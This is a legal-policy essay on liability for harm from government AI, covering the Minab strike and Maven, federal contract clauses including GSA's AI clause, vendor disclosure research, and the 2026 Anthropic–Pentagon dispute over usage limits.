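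Some accounts put little or no blame on AI. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that in March, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans. Crootof (2026) holds the Pentagon responsible in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*. These accounts are compatible with the later reports about Maven, because a stale database and reliance on software to catch an error that nobody had instructed it to look for are both human failures.

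Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company did not know exactly how the military had used its models, but that the use did not violate Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision. The Next Web objected that a company that doesn't know how its model was used can't know whether a human really decided. The objection is fair, because Anthropic can say what its contract required but has no way of checking whether an officer examined the file or merely approved it.

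### Who could sue over Minab?

The table shows where each claim would probably fail in an American court. The last two rows cover a similar hypothetical error, in which the system mistakes an American unit for the enemy.

| Person suing | Defendant | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Victims' families | United States | Fails at once, because the injury happened abroad and in combat |
| Victims' families | Individual officials | Fails at once, because the government replaces them as defendant and courts refuse new constitutional claims |
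| Victims' families | Palantir | Might survive the first objections, then probably fails over secret evidence or the military's own role |
| Victims' families | Anthropic | Probably fails for lack of evidence that Claude contributed |
| Injured American soldier | United States | Fails under *Feres* |
| Injured American soldier | Supplier | Can proceed if the military neither ordered nor authorized the fault |

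*Hencely* made the claim against Palantir more plausible. The families could argue that a reasonable supplier would have made Maven warn its users when intelligence was years old. Palantir's statement that this was not its job is partly a claim about its contract. If the contract did require such a warning, Palantir would be in much the same position as Fluor. But if officers had considered the warning and rejected it to save time, the military made the decision to omit it, and the claim should fail.

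The contract may well not have mentioned the warning. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm. In that case, Palantir would not have the *Boyle* defense, since nobody in the government would have chosen to leave the warning out. But the families would still have to persuade a court that a software company owes a duty of care to people near a target, possibly under Iranian law, and show that officers would have heeded the warning.

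After the strike, Palantir reportedly added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. Under federal evidence rules, the families could not use this change to prove that the earlier version was defective, because allowing that could discourage companies from making repairs. They could use it to show that the function was possible, if Palantir denied it.

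Palantir might also invoke the *political question doctrine*, under which courts leave some matters to Congress and the president. In 1998, American missiles destroyed a Sudanese medicine factory that the government had linked to Osama bin Laden. The owners sued, saying this was a mistake. In *El-Shifa v. United States* (2010), the D.C. Circuit held that judges could not decide whether the strike was justified. The Ninth Circuit had rejected a similar argument in *Koohi*, reasoning that courts know how to judge negligence. A suit about a missing warning is closer to *Koohi*, as long as the families don't ask the court whether the base beside the school was a proper target.

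Secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle. Under the state secrets privilege, the government can keep evidence out of a lawsuit if revealing it would endanger national security, even if the government isn't a party. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit dismissed a suit against Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary accused of arranging flights on which the CIA sent prisoners abroad for torture, because continuing the case would have risked exposing state secrets. The government has not ruled out using the privilege in *Hencely*, a case about guarding a base. It would have much more reason to use it to keep secret how Maven ranks targets.

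The privilege would weaken the claim against Anthropic even more, because the families would need the military's records to learn whether any model processed the school's file, and Anthropic doesn't have those records.

### Payments at the government's discretion

The families might still receive money from the Pentagon, which can make condolence payments without admitting fault. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people, and the military offered $6,000 for each death. At that rate, payments for 156 deaths in Minab would total $936,000.

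The families of Flight 655 eventually did much better, although they had lost in court. Iran had sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, and in a 1996 settlement the United States agreed to pay the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million, with $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each of the others. At those rates, compensation for the deaths in O'Connor's count in Minab would total between $23 million and $29 million, depending on how many of the 36 adults had jobs. But Iran has fewer ways to bring such a case now, partly because the United States has withdrawn from a 1955 treaty between the two countries that Iran had relied on.

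A 2019 law allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $3 million a year on condolence payments worldwide. The law, as Congress passed it, required a local commander to first find that the recipient was friendly to the United States, a condition that could exclude many people in Minab. A family that the Pentagon turns down can't ask a court to order the payment.

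## How do government contracts divide the risk?

A company that has to compensate a victim may recover some of the money from the other parties, depending on their contracts. Suppose the benefits recipient sues the integrator for negligence and wins $200,000. The integrator would like the agency to pay a share because its quota helped cause the eviction, and the provider to pay a share because its model misread the wage. Under the usual contracts, the integrator would probably pay most of the $200,000.

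These contract terms don't reduce what the recipient can claim. If the agency and the integrator agree that the integrator owes nothing when someone loses a home, the agreement binds only them, because the recipient never signed it.

The recipient usually can't enforce the companies' promises to the agency, either. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), a county sued drug companies, alleging that they had charged its clinics more than the companies' agreements with the federal government allowed. The Supreme Court held that the county could not sue over those agreements, even though the price limits were meant to benefit such clinics. A contract can still help show that a company was careless, for example if the integrator promised to test the system on real wage records and didn't.

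### What the seller owes the agency

Agencies buy commercial software on standard terms from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook. Under clause 52.212-4, the seller does not owe the government *consequential damages* for defects in anything the government has accepted, unless an express warranty provides otherwise. Consequential damages are losses that a defect causes indirectly, not the cost of repairing or replacing the product.

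Say the benefits agency pays $3 million for its system, accepts it, and later discovers that the software drops pay periods. The agency may be able to make the integrator repair the software. But if staff also have to recheck old flags at a cost of $900,000, the agency will probably have to pay for that itself.

Acceptance therefore limits the agency's rights. Before accepting the system, the agency can refuse it or insist on corrections. Afterward, under the clause's long-standing wording, the agency must act within a reasonable time after it should have found the defect, and before the product has substantially changed for any reason other than the defect. An agency that has since tuned the model or installed a new version may have trouble meeting the second condition.

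The same clause makes the seller indemnify the government if the product infringes someone's patent or copyright. It contains no similar promise about wrongful evictions. An agency could ask for one, but it would have to bargain for it and probably pay a higher price.

The government began rewriting its purchasing rules in 2025. According to the law blog Inside Government Contracts, agencies have adopted the new text through *deviations*, which let them depart from the official regulation before formal rulemaking. The Department of Commerce (2025), for example, made part of the new text effective on January 15, 2026. The commercial terms kept their number through the overhaul. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy from, still used the number 552.212-4 for its own version in a March 2026 draft.

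### Why the agency can't promise to cover the seller

Model providers' ordinary business terms often make the customer pay if someone sues the provider over how the customer used the model. A federal hospital, unlike a private one, generally can't accept such a term, because the Anti-Deficiency Act forbids federal employees to commit the government to spending that Congress has not funded. An open-ended indemnity is such a commitment, since nobody knows in advance how large the bill will be.

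Online terms of service made this a practical problem, because a federal employee could accept an unlimited indemnity by clicking "I agree". In 2012 the Justice Department concluded that an employee with the authority to make contracts could violate the Act this way. A standard term in federal contracts now makes such promises unenforceable against the government.

An agency can promise to indemnify a company up to a fixed amount if the agency already has the money. With a $5 million cap, it would have to keep $5 million available for a lawsuit that might never happen, and few managers would want to take that from their programs. If a contract reimburses a company's costs instead of paying a fixed price, a standard clause can cover some claims by outsiders, but only while appropriated money is available. Public Law 85-804 and the SAFETY Act authorize broader protection for unusual risks.

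A supplier without such a promise may have to bear the loss itself, as *Hercules v. United States* (1996) showed. During the Vietnam War, the government ordered chemical companies to make the herbicide Agent Orange to its specifications. Veterans later blamed the chemical for their illnesses, and the manufacturers settled for $180 million in 1984, four years before *Boyle*. Two of them asked the government to reimburse their shares, about $19 million and $3 million. The Supreme Court refused to find an unwritten promise of indemnity in their contracts, partly because the Anti-Deficiency Act would normally have prevented officials from making one.

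The integrator in the benefits example will therefore get little or nothing from the agency. The integrator's contract with the provider may not help much either, because terms for access to a model commonly cap the provider's liability at what the customer paid over the previous year. If the integrator paid $40,000, it could recover at most $40,000 of the $200,000, and only if the provider broke the contract. The law firm Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs but gets its model under a click-through agreement it can't negotiate. Such a company is probably less able to pay a large judgment than either the agency or the provider.

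A provider that sells directly to an agency has the same problem with indemnity. It can charge more, buy insurance or prohibit the riskiest uses in its usage policy.

### If the provider misstates its safeguards

Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly lies to get government money must pay three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of about $14,000 to $29,000 for each false claim. Each invoice can count as a separate claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. If a company made up an error rate to sell an agency a $3 million system, and a court found the system worthless, the company could owe $9 million plus penalties.

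A whistleblower can bring the case on the government's behalf and keep up to 30 percent of the recovery. This matters for AI because an engineer inside the company may be the only person who knows that a filter doesn't work.

The leading case on lies by omission, *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), began with the death of a teenager, Yarushka Rivera. Medicaid, the public health program, had paid for her treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic, and her parents later learned that many of the clinic's staff lacked the required qualifications. The Supreme Court held that a company can commit fraud by billing for specific services while hiding that it broke an important requirement. It added that if the government knows about a violation and keeps paying, this is strong evidence that the requirement was not important to the payment.

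An agency's tolerance of a known problem can therefore protect a provider. If the provider tells the agency that its new filter misses a third of dangerous requests, and the agency still pays the next invoice, a later fraud claim will be hard to win. The Act at least gives providers a reason to tell the agency about such problems.

The government can recover money from a contractor even if nobody was hurt. In 2025 Illumina, a maker of genetic sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million, without admitting liability, over allegations that it had misrepresented the cybersecurity of machines it sold to federal agencies. The government argued that the claims were false whether or not any hacker had broken in. A model provider that describes safety tests it never ran could face the same kind of case.

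However, the Act gives the money to the government and the whistleblower, not to the person harmed by the product. Rivera's parents could receive money under the Act only because they brought the case themselves.

### Agreements outside the ordinary rules

The Defense Department can buy new technology through *other transaction agreements*, which Congress created to attract companies that avoid ordinary government contracts. The department's 2025 awards to the four model providers included prototype agreements of this kind. Anthropic's was worth up to $200 million over two years. If a prototype succeeds, the department can often award the follow-on production work without another competition.

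The Federal Acquisition Regulation mostly doesn't apply to these agreements, so the two sides negotiate liability themselves, and the seller has no automatic protection from consequential damages. If the agreement doesn't mention liability, ordinary contract law could make the seller pay for losses that both sides could have foreseen, so a careful seller will ask for a cap. The Anti-Deficiency Act still bars the government from promising an open-ended indemnity, and the False Claims Act still punishes sellers who lie to the government. Outsiders have trouble obtaining these agreements, so a victim may not know which side agreed to do what.

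### What agencies have to check

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. Neither applies to national security systems, so they do not govern how the military selects targets.

M-25-21 sets minimum practices for *high-impact AI*, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A system that stops benefits would almost certainly qualify. The agency must test the system before using it, write an assessment of its likely effects, monitor it, train the staff who use it, and give people harmed by the system a way to have a human review the decision. An agency that can't examine the model can test it by sending it questions and checking the answers. Agencies had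 a year to comply and were then supposed to stop using noncompliant systems, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

The benefits agency should therefore have run a trial on real files. If it skipped the trial, the recipient could argue that the agency had no discretion to skip a mandatory step, as in *Berkovitz*. This argument is promising but uncertain, because the memorandum leaves agencies much choice about how to test, and a court might treat it as internal guidance.

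M-25-22 requires contracts to protect government data, bar the vendor from training commercial models on nonpublic data without permission, and let the agency monitor the system's performance. Contracts must also let the agency carry out the practices in M-25-21. Neither memorandum specifies who compensates a person harmed by the system.

### GSA's AI clause

According to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, GSA drafted an AI contract clause (552.239-7001) under M-25-22. The clause went through three very different versions in 2026.

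The first came out in March, shortly after what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* calls the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". That draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required the contractor to license its AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". The system could not refuse a request because of the contractor's or the provider's own policies. But GSA added that no company would have to retrain its model or change its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

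Under the draft, the license would have overridden the usage policy, and runtime filters that enforced the provider's policies would have had to be removed. Refusals learned in training could apparently have stayed, since removing them usually means changing the weights. The draft left unclear whether a trained refusal would still put the contractor in breach.

The March draft also made the contractor responsible for its provider's compliance. In Baker Botts's example, the 200-person company would have had to vouch for a much larger company that it couldn't control.

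GSA published a substantially different draft on June 17. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) explains that it dropped both the license for any lawful purpose and the bar on refusals. The new draft would let the government use the system only for the work described in the contract, and only through features already on the market. A provider's ordinary usage limits would be much less likely to conflict with this narrower license. The Pentagon has its own policy of demanding "any lawful use" terms.

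The June draft required contractors to ensure that a model was truthful and free of ideological bias, whereas before they only had to make "commercial efforts" to do so. It also divided the companies behind a model into four roles, each with its own obligations. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) pointed out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that these obligations could apply to companies that had no contract with the government.

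More than 75 comments followed. GSA released the final text as a deviation at the end of September, and it took effect on October 19. GSA can rescind it or replace it through formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. The table compares the three versions.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final text |
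|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The contractor supplies AI or uses it to do the work | A language model processes government data, with exceptions for common products | The government is buying a product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Companies behind the contractor | Contractor answers for every AI provider | Separate obligations for four roles | Obligations pass to subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |
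| Truthfulness | "Commercial efforts" | Contractor must ensure it | "Reasonable efforts" |
| Suspension by the government | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Contractor's share of the cost of removing a system after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped at a percentage set by the contracting officer | Capped at 25 percent of the affected order |

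### Reading the final text for risk

GSA's final AI contract clause overrides any conflicting company policy or terms of service, including terms that a user accepts by clicking, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A provider therefore can't use its own terms to avoid its obligations under the clause. But a usage policy that doesn't conflict with the clause can still apply.

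The main contractor must pass the clause down to certain subcontractors, use "best efforts" to vet them, and keep records to prove it. Wiley says a company counts as a subcontractor only if it processes, transmits or otherwise handles government data. Will reports that the chipmaker Nvidia had asked for a similar limit, arguing, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

This makes more sense for protecting data than for preventing bad decisions. A provider that hosts its model falls under the clause because it handles the agency's files. But if it hands over a finished model to run on someone else's computers, as Anthropic does with Claude Gov, it could argue that it never handles government data, even though the training it gave the model would still have shaped every answer. The main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause but may have no way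 to make the provider cooperate.

The contractor has 72 hours to tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause, and seven days to report a change that significantly increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the model less accurate. These notices could prevent harm if someone at the agency reads and acts on them. If a provider reports that its new model is worse at reading tables, for example, the benefits agency can suspend the system and retest it on pay records.

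If the agency keeps using the system, the same notice could make it harder for a victim to get compensation. The agency could claim that continuing was a policy choice and rely on the discretionary function exception. If the agency renewed the contract without asking for a repair, the supplier might also have a *Boyle* defense, as in *Lewis v. Babcock Industries*. If both defenses succeed, the victim gets nothing, even though both companies and the agency knew about the danger.

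The notice could also help a victim by showing what the agency knew. That would matter if the agency had broken a specific rule and so could not use discretion as a defense. A supplier that found the problem but sent no notice would have a weaker *Boyle* defense and might face a claim under the False Claims Act.

The 25 percent cap applies only to the cost of removing a system after the government terminates an order for cause. On a $3 million order, the contractor would owe at most $750,000 of that cost. Neither Will nor Wiley describes any term in the final text about who compensates an injured member of the public. The recipient's claim would therefore still depend on injury law. If the integrator lost, it would have the same trouble getting the agency or the provider to contribute.

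### Can an agency rely on what vendors tell it?

Contract terms about testing and disclosure help only if agencies learn something useful from them. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines what AI vendors tell governments in the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, wrote the form, and more than 300 public organizations have used it.

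The researchers collected 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers independently scored how much vendors disclosed in the forms, using a three-point scale and a published guide to transparency in government AI, and then settled their disagreements by discussion. The scores do not measure whether the disclosures were true.

Vendors did best at describing what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score. They did much worse at providing the information an agency would need to predict mistakes. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, often for answers that could describe almost any system. One vendor wrote only that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images".

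Twenty-one forms gave no performance results. Most of these named a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. Other vendors gave a number, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", but did not describe the test. The benefits agency could not use that figure without knowing whether the test included wage records and whether the errors were harmless typos or false accusations. One vendor answered the question about performance by stating how much time its product saved on writing reports.

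The interviews suggest why. Many vendors saw the form as a chance to advertise, partly because the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry. Others worried that public records laws would expose their methods to competitors. Integrators often couldn't answer the questions because the company that trained the underlying model hadn't told them. Cobbe and colleagues call this the accountability horizon. Stricter contracts with integrators won't solve this problem if integrators have no leverage over providers.

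Some agencies didn't ask for much. One city finance specialist said they cared only about how the product solved the problem, not about the programming. But agency staff also said the forms were a good way to start a conversation, and one said that a vendor had been more open because it trusted the agency not to use the answers against it.

Legal penalties could damage that trust by encouraging vendors to make vague claims unless the agency insists on a number. A vendor that writes "95 percent accurate" risks a fraud claim if it made the number up, while one that writes "highly accurate" risks very little.

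The study is limited evidence about federal contracts. Completing the form was largely voluntary, most of the vendors interviewed had 50 employees or fewer, and the customers were state and local governments. A federal agency spending millions could demand better answers. The researchers also worked as volunteers with the coalition, which gave them access but made them less independent of it.

Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the forms to begin discussions and relying on independent audits, trial runs and direct testing to judge quality. The final GSA clause makes direct testing easier because it gives the government the right to run its own automated assessments of a model, but an agency has to choose to use that right. The benefits agency would learn more from a test on 500 of its own old pay records than from any of the 39 forms.

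## Who answers when the government wants a safeguard removed?

A provider can lower its risk of being sued by forbidding uses it expects its model to handle badly, but the agency may want those uses. In 2026 the Defense Department and Anthropic went to court after the company refused to drop two such limits.

### The limits Anthropic kept

In fall 2025 the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools. It told Anthropic to remove every restriction in its usage policy and to let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". According to the Northern District of California's August 27 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and attacks it without a person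 deciding.

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. His memorandum required every department contract for AI services to include an *"any lawful use" clause*, which lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, even one the provider's usage policy prohibits.

Amodei explained Anthropic's reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the department's negotiator. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. He also wrote that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect more about Americans than its user intended, and that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

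Michael later said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. He described this as Anthropic claiming a role in approving military operations. The court found no evidence that the company had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policy.

On February 24 Hegseth told Amodei that the concerns were "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, the department would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label Congress created for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. Hegseth also raised the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs, even though the department was threatening to ban Claude as dangerous.

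Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on March 3. On March 4 Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

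### Two courts, two answers

The Northern District of California held that the government punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. The department said it acted only because Anthropic refused a contract term, but it had accepted the same limits for two years while praising Claude and giving the company a top secret clearance. The government also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said, so accepting the term apparently would not have protected the company.

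The court also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. The department's four-page risk memo assumed that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, a mistake the company could easily have corrected.

The designation also violated the statute. The law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and the court read that as covering secret attacks, not a supplier that openly insists on a contract term. The department never explained why milder measures would not work. Michael wrote the risk assessment while negotiating with the company, although department rules assign the assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

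Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and the court left the department free to buy from someone else. The court did not strike down the "any lawful use" policy or consider who would have to compensate a person harmed after a provider dropped a limit.

The department had also excluded Claude under a 2018 statute, which requires challenges to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit. The table compares that court's September 25 decision with the California ruling.

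| Question | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage or interference does the statute cover? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition of a supply chain risk? | No; it had openly refused a contract term | Yes; restrictions in Claude had blocked government tasks and might do so again |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No; it reacted to the refusal of an essential contract term |
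| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No; it had none before the government acted | Yes; it got prompt notice and could contest the decision afterward |

The courts drew opposite conclusions from the same history. The California court took the department's long tolerance of the limits as a sign that Anthropic's refusal to drop them was not the real reason for the punishment. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that Anthropic had also advocated AI safety for years without suffering for it (quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). Because the department acted only when the negotiations failed, the D.C. Circuit concluded that speech was not the reason. That inference is reasonable for a decision to stop buying Claude, but it can't explain an order that a company making army boots must stop using Claude in its payroll office.

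Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 statute did not authorize the exclusion. At the argument in May, she had called the department's actions a "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words describe different threats. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

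On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending when Morse wrote about it on November 20. In California, the government had appealed the temporary order the court issued in March, and the Ninth Circuit put that appeal on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

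Meanwhile, the department had moved 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by September 10, according to the Pentagon technology chief quoted in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department expected to move the rest by October.

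### What OpenAI accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns. At least one other vendor, OpenAI, did ask for limits. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department on the day Hegseth broke with Anthropic, and published part of the agreement's wording.

According to OpenAI, the department may use its models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI soon added wording against intentionally using them for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety software switched on and keep its security-cleared employees involved.

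Amodei called these protections "safety theater" in a memo to employees that reached the press. He runs a competitor and wrote the memo within hours of losing the government's business, but his criticism has some merit. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons applied regardless of the department's policy, while OpenAI's gets weaker if the department relaxes its policy.

OpenAI may still have kept more practical control than Anthropic, because a provider that runs the model itself can block requests. Anthropic could not do this with Claude Gov. A provider that runs the model also takes on more legal risk, because it has to keep its filters running.

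### Who should set the limits?

The department's argument rests on democracy, since voters choose the president and Congress writes the laws that bind the military, while nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier added its own rules, a commander might need to know which company's model had produced an answer before acting on it. A supplier might also interpret its rules more strictly after a war started. The D.C. Circuit noted that a dispute over whether Anthropic's limits covered an operation abroad had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

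Anthropic can answer that it stated its limits before the sale, and that a buyer who dislikes them can choose another supplier. That answer was weaker in early 2026, when the department had no other leading model on its classified networks. Even a well-founded limit gives a company power over the military if the military can't replace the product quickly.

Anthropic's own argument is about reliability. A crane manufacturer can state a maximum load, because it knows when the crane will tip over, without deciding what its customers build. Suppose a model that monitors a road flags every hostile vehicle but also 1 percent of civilian ones. If 10,000 vehicles pass and 20 are hostile, it will flag those 20 and about 100 civilian vehicles. A person who checks each flagged vehicle could spare most of the civilians, whereas an autonomous weapon would attack every flagged vehicle.

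The provider may well know that error rate before the department does, but the department tests models too and knows more about the road. A limit based on reliability should also come with test results, and it should loosen as the model improves.

This argument works less well for surveillance. Anthropic worried that Claude would collect too much by mistake, but it also thought the law was out of date, and a model that watched Americans without error would make that problem worse. Whether the government should have such a tool is a political question on which a model provider has no special authority.

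Despite the lack of special authority, "any lawful use" is an inadequate standard because the law leaves so much open. No federal statute bans autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite its own directive requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements from data brokers, often without the warrant they would need to collect the records themselves, and AI makes these records easy to combine. The European Union's AI Act would not settle these questions even in Europe because, as Constantin points out, it excludes defense. Government lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, and immunity and secrecy keep judges from reviewing many of their decisions.

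The limits that providers set are no firmer. Anthropic gave up most of its own in negotiations, and a provider that refuses to do so can lose the contract to one that agrees. If the government watches someone in breach of a provider's usage policy, that person generally can't enforce the policy. For now, the public depends on whatever the department and its suppliers negotiate. Congress could write limits that bind the department and every supplier, and that an injured person could enforce.

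### When the agency orders the removal in writing

Neither ruling dealt with liability for harm, so any prediction of what would happen if an agency had a safeguard removed and someone got hurt rests on older cases, mainly *Boyle*. Based on those cases, a provider that warns of the danger and then does what the agency wants may be better protected than one that was never asked.

Suppose the model in the benefits example normally declines to calculate an overpayment if a file doesn't state the pay period. It declines 400 files out of 10,000, and officials have to read those themselves. The agency wants to save that time. The provider warns the agency in writing that if the model has to guess, it will get about 100 of the 400 wrong and falsely accuse those people. The agency replies that the model must always give an amount. The provider retrains it, and one of the people falsely accused loses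 their home.

The provider now comes close to meeting all three *Boyle* conditions. An official considered the exact feature that caused the harm and approved a precise instruction about it, the model followed that instruction, and the provider disclosed the danger it knew about. If a court applied *Boyle* to civilian agencies, the recipient would probably lose a suit against the provider. The provider could also raise a *Yearsley* defense, because the agency directed the change.

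The agency is probably immune as well. The discretionary function exception covers choices like weighing false accusations against staff time, and the exchange of letters proves that the agency made that choice. The provider's warning therefore helps protect both the provider and the agency.

At five minutes a file, reading all 400 would take officials about 33 hours. If each false accusation costs its victim $5,000 on average, saving those hours causes $500,000 of harm, and neither the agency nor the provider has to pay for it. The law should still encourage the warning, because the agency may change its mind. But once the agency has rejected it, liability gives nobody a reason to protect the 100 people.

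The recipient has two possible responses. If a binding rule required the agency to verify each overpayment, the agency had no discretion to act on a guess. The provider might also have reduced the danger without disobeying the agency, for instance by having the model give an amount and mark it as a guess, so that an official would know to open the file. If the agency's order allowed that, state law and the contract did not conflict, and the *Boyle* defense should fail.

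The provider's position is stronger in a military case because *Boyle* clearly applies to military equipment. If a soldier were hurt after the military ordered a safeguard removed, *Feres* would bar the soldier from suing the United States, and the soldier probably could not recover from the provider either. The soldier would still have military disability benefits, which a civilian abroad would not have.

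Anthropic might have had further protection if the department had carried out Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act. Under the Act, nobody is liable for damages that result from complying with an order issued under it. Courts have not settled how far this protection applies in injury suits. In *Hercules*, the Agent Orange case, the Supreme Court said the provision gives a company a defense but does not require the government to reimburse a company that loses anyway.

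### Is permission a specification?

An "any lawful use" clause is much vaguer than the order in the benefits example because it describes what the customer may do with the model, not how the provider must build it. Similarly, a buyer's right to fly a helicopter anywhere does not mean the buyer approved the design of its escape hatch. Under *Hencely*, the military's instruction to hire Afghans likewise did not authorize Fluor to leave one unsupervised. *Boyle* should therefore give little protection to a provider that signs the clause and says nothing more.

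The provider could reply that it can't keep a filter that blocks lawful requests and still give the department every lawful use, as the clause requires. The clause therefore conflicts with any state law that requires such a filter. But under *Boyle*, the defense also depends on whether an official considered the feature, and someone who inserts the same clause into every contract has not considered any particular filter. The table shows how the defense would probably get stronger as the instruction gets more specific.

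| What the government writes | Is the specification precise enough for *Boyle*? |
|---|---|
| The government may use the model for any lawful purpose | Probably not; it says nothing about design |
| The model must not refuse any lawful request | Doubtful; it demands a result, but nobody has weighed a particular safeguard |
| Remove this filter, after a warning about what it prevents | Probably, for harm that the filter would have prevented |
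| Remove this filter, and a different flaw causes the harm | No |

GSA's first draft clause, which barred refusals based on company policy, would have belonged in the second row.

The two limits that Anthropic refused to drop don't fit this table well, because they existed only in the contract and deleting them would not have changed Claude. If Anthropic had dropped them and a weapon running on Claude had then killed the wrong people, the victims could not have claimed that a design feature was missing, so they would have had to argue that Anthropic supplied a model for a job it knew the model could not do.

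Anthropic's best answer would have been that putting Claude in charge of a weapon was the military's own decision, the kind of act for which *Hencely* left open a possible defense. Amodei's emails explaining to the department why Claude was not reliable enough would have supported that answer. A provider that had the same doubts but signed without mentioning them would be in a much worse position, because its doubts would be evidence that it knew of the danger and it would have no warning to point to.

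*Boyle* may apply more easily to the models replacing Claude. Vincent reported that the department had begun using leading models tuned for the military. Tuning gives officials more opportunities to say which refusals they want removed, and so to approve specific features in writing.

### If the use turns out to be illegal

A provider would be partly right to assume that it is not responsible for illegal uses, since the clause permits only lawful ones. If officials break the law with a model that the provider can't see or control, the victim would struggle to show what the provider did wrong. Several appeals courts have held that the discretionary function exception does not protect officials who violate the Constitution, so the government itself may be easier to sue, if the victim ever learns what happened.

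*Yearsley* protects a contractor only if the government had the power to authorize the work. Suppose department lawyers approve a surveillance program in 2027, the provider removes a filter so that the program can run, and a court finds in 2031 that the program was illegal from the start. Although the provider relied on the government's assurance, *Yearsley* should not protect it, because the government had no power to authorize an illegal search.

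*Boyle* might still protect a provider that removed the filter if the filter also blocked legal work, because the department could then properly have ordered the removal. If the filter's only purpose was to prevent illegal searches, the department had no legitimate reason to remove it, and a court would have little reason to protect the provider.

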